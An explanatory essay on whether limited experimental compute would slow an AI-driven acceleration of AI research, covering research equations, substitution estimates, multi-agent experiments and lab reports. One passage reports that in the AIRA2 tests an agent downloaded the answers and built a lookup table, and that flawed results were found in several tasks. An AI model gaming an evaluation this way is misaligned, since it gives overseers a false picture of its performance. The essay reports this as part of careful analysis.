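Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and 10,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips each. At the 2025 exchange rate of 0.07 chips per AI worker, it could run 900 AI researchers on 63 chips. But the 1,000 researchers would then have only about ten chips each for experiments. Research probably takes more inference than the software tasks behind that exchange rate, but even if every AI researcher needed a whole chip, about nine chips per researcher would be left for experiments.

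Experimental compute per researcher is a capital-to-labour ratio within the laboratory. Adding AI researchers lowers this ratio because running them is cheap, while supplying them with compute for experiments is expensive.

### The research equation

Economists usually describe research with an equation that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI:

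improvement per year = constant × A^φ × R^λ.

A is the quality of the algorithms, measured by how much work a chip does with them, and R is research effort.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress, but if it is 0.5, a hundred times the researchers make ten times the progress, because many of them try the same ideas. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes rather than measures a value of 0.5 for research compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the pace of progress.

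A constant λ also implies that every doubling of researchers speeds up research by the same proportion. Trammell disputes this in a report that Bogaart and colleagues summarise. He argues that the standard models ignore limits on how far people or machines can divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. If some experiments have to wait for the results of others, as in the agent teams described earlier, λ would fall as the number of researchers grew.

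The exponent φ describes how progress so far affects further progress. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth of algorithm quality:

growth = constant × A^(φ − 1) × R^λ.

If φ is below 1, each percentage gain in algorithms takes more research than the last, so a human staff of fixed size would improve them at a falling percentage rate. With φ at 0.5, for example, that rate halves once the algorithms are four times as good.

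Now suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does, and that better algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more copies. Once AI does nearly all the research, R rises in proportion to A, and

growth = constant × A^(φ + λ − 1).

Progress speeds up if φ + λ is greater than 1. If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, each doubling of algorithm quality makes growth 15 per cent faster. With λ at 0.3 and φ unchanged, each doubling makes growth 13 per cent slower.

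The same condition can be written as λ/(1 − φ) > 1. This ratio, the return to research, is the number of times algorithm quality eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put it at about 1, because they take both algorithm quality and research inputs to have grown threefold a year. That is on the dividing line, and the inputs are rough. They list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year, which would make the return about 2.1.

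### When experimental compute stays fixed

So far R has included only researchers. Whitfill and Wu define R as a CES combination of researchers and experimental compute, with elasticity of substitution σ. The next table gives the two inputs equal weight and shows how much research effort rises if the number of researchers grows but experimental compute doesn't.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
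|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing experiments by choosing and designing them better, and progress accelerates on its own if φ + λ is greater than 1, as before. When σ is 1, only the researchers' share of research effort counts. With γ for the share of compute, the condition becomes

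φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1.

When σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and progress can keep accelerating only if φ itself is above 1. In that case a fixed team of humans would also make ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Even in the middle case, multiplying only the researchers falls far short of making progress accelerate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses growth rates equivalent to about threefold a year for algorithms, 3.7-fold for research compute and 2.3-fold for staff, and gives compute two thirds of the weight among the inputs. The return to research is then just under 1 if all inputs grow together, and about a third of that if only the number of researchers grows.

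### Two estimates from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for the years 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should respond by buying a lot more compute per researcher. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible,

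ln(compute per researcher) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute),

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. The slope was 2.58, which means that when compute halved in price relative to wages, companies used about six times as much of it per researcher. On this evidence, researchers and compute replace each other easily.

But AI research may depend on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. A technique that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so researchers may need to test it close to the size of the company's largest models. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore counts how many experiments of that size a company can run. Each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper, because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, whereas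 they would have spent a shrinking share if researchers could easily have replaced these experiments. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that can't replace each other, like left and right shoes.

| Data used | σ, counting compute | σ, counting large experiments |
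|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but in the last row the first estimate falls below 1, the value that separates the two outcomes. The second estimate has a more serious problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute and set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. If companies in fact ran more or fewer of them over time, the estimate could be badly wrong.

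The one-third figure comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year implies nearly the reverse, with about nine times as much compute going to other research as to final training runs. The two figures probably rest on different definitions of training. A wrong ratio would not bias σ if it stayed the same throughout, but there is little evidence that it did.

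Adding the size of training runs changed the first estimate, which should not have happened if the first version were right. This is a point in favour of the second version. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

### The case that experiments won't hold research back

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, had already answered much of this. It responds to an argument by Epoch AI, which cited an estimate of about 0.7 for σ between capital and labour in US factories. If the same value held for AI research, unlimited researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold.

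Davidson thinks a ceiling that low is implausible because unlimited brilliant researchers could shrink experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software in the laboratory. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent savings. He also points out that the factory estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while AI could raise it by many powers of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

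Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithm quality doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and, at a given level of model ability, twice as many experiments. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for acceleration is again φ + λ > 1.

Better algorithms allow more experiments only if the experimental models can stay at a fixed level of ability. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms raise the ability of the largest models and the experimental ones equally, so the number of experiments near the frontier stays the same. A company could avoid this for a while by not making its largest models any more capable.

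Davidson doubts that researchers need such large experiments. He argues that over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, but weaker evidence about any single company, because the leading developers also acquired a growing share of the world's chips.

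On the other side, many algorithmic improvements help most in large training runs, as mentioned earlier. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability is

C = T × (the smaller of A and T),

where T is training compute. If T stays fixed, better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T, however many researchers work on them. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because large models were what they were building. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for other kinds.

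Davidson guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. If so, the shortage of experiments would hardly matter until AI had multiplied research labour many thousandfold. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI research could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, and calls these numbers very tentative. Simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* suggest that, with compute held constant, AI progress over one year could easily be more than three times as fast as in recent years and might be more than ten times as fast, but could not be 30 times as fast without a major change in methods.

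A company could test much of this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of research labour and experimental compute, using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Eight research agents with a chip each

One experiment, reported in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), varied the number of AI researchers. It tested a system from Meta on 30 machine-learning competitions originally entered by people. Up to eight agents worked for 72 hours, each with its own H200 chip to train and test models. Whenever an agent was free, a coordinating program gave it one or two of the better solutions so far to improve or combine. The agents never saw the data used to score them. The score is the percentage of human competitors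 that the system would have beaten.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, without sharing solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to runs with one, two, four and eight agents. With N for the number of agents and t for hours,

score = 100 × g/(g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1).

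The formula matches the published scores if its logarithms are base 10. For eight agents and 24 hours, it gives a score of 74, close to the measured 71.8.

According to the formula, one agent would need about 36 hours to reach the score that eight agents reach in three, so eight times the resources make the work about 12 times as fast. Much of this speedup comes from sharing, since eight agents that never saw each other's solutions ended up only slightly ahead of a single agent. The formula also implies that when the budget of chip time doubles, the number of agents and the length of the run should each grow by a factor of about 1.4.

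These results don't give a reliable estimate of λ. Every extra agent brought its own chip, so the ratio of experimental compute to researchers never changed, and the experiment didn't test what happens when researchers have to share compute. The largest test had only eight agents, and going from four to eight made no difference after 72 hours. The score is also capped at 100, so gains have to shrink as agents approach that limit. Finally, beating entrants in a competition is a much narrower task than finding a better way to train leading models.

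Such scores can mislead. In a second test, the system beat the best published result on 11 of 20 research tasks, but when Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the code, they found problems with five of the 11. In one case, an agent had downloaded the answers and built a lookup table from them.

### More agents at work, but how much more progress?

Companies publish much more about how heavily they use AI in research than about what they gain from it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation used over $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used over $7,000. The software developer Simon Willison reads the company's chart as showing a median near zero in February and about $150 in June. The monthly doubling that Epoch AI found in October was in this same kind of spending. Cunningham and colleagues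 quote a company statement that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

By August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. If a day of agent time were worth a day of human time, research effort would have risen about fourfold, and with λ at 0.5 the pace of progress would have doubled. But a day of agent time could be worth much more or much less than a person's day.

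OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents wrote, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Experiments per researcher reached a record high in August, but the company's compute had also grown, so the agents may not have been the main cause.

The company's experience in August also suggests that chips are a constraint. After it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, chip use for models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, so researchers seem to have had plenty of other experiments waiting.

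Anthropic estimated in September, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test at difficult points in real research sessions, in which Claude's choice of next step was at least as good as the human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

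None of these figures measures the rate of progress. If people did as much research as before and Claude's work made up 26 per cent of the new total, total effort would be 35 per cent higher. With λ at 0.5, progress would be only 16 per cent faster. This estimate leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead, so the true effect is probably larger. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's judgement in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

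Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader of the laboratory, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true if ideas are getting harder to find, because a laboratory then needs more research effort every year to keep its pace, and AI may be supplying much of the increase.

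The work that still needs people could limit progress even if chips don't. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, some of which only people can do. More efficient AI increases the effort going into the other tasks, while more capable AI also reduces the number of tasks that need people. The model omits experimental compute, so it covers only one of the two possible bottlenecks.

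### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues avoid needing a value for σ by asking how much each gain in capability adds to research effort. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling training efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. The loop therefore sustains its own acceleration if 4.5 extra points at least double research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

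Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point added about 9 per cent. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The fourfold figure doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement that research is less than twice as fast, because with λ at 0.5 even four times the effort would only double the pace.

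The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold and research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research is 1.6 and the threshold falls to between 9 and 10 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that the gain per point is rising, because recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

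Such an acceleration might not last. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that stage's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Genewein and colleagues also expect frictions to slow the feedback at some point, but they consider the timing unknown because the automation of AI research has only just begun.

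Faster AI research also doesn't necessarily make models improve faster at other work. AI researchers do best on tasks where a computer can quickly check the result, such as making a program run faster. Algorithms found this way could make models much better at coding and mathematics, and so at AI research, but only slightly better at settling disputed insurance claims.
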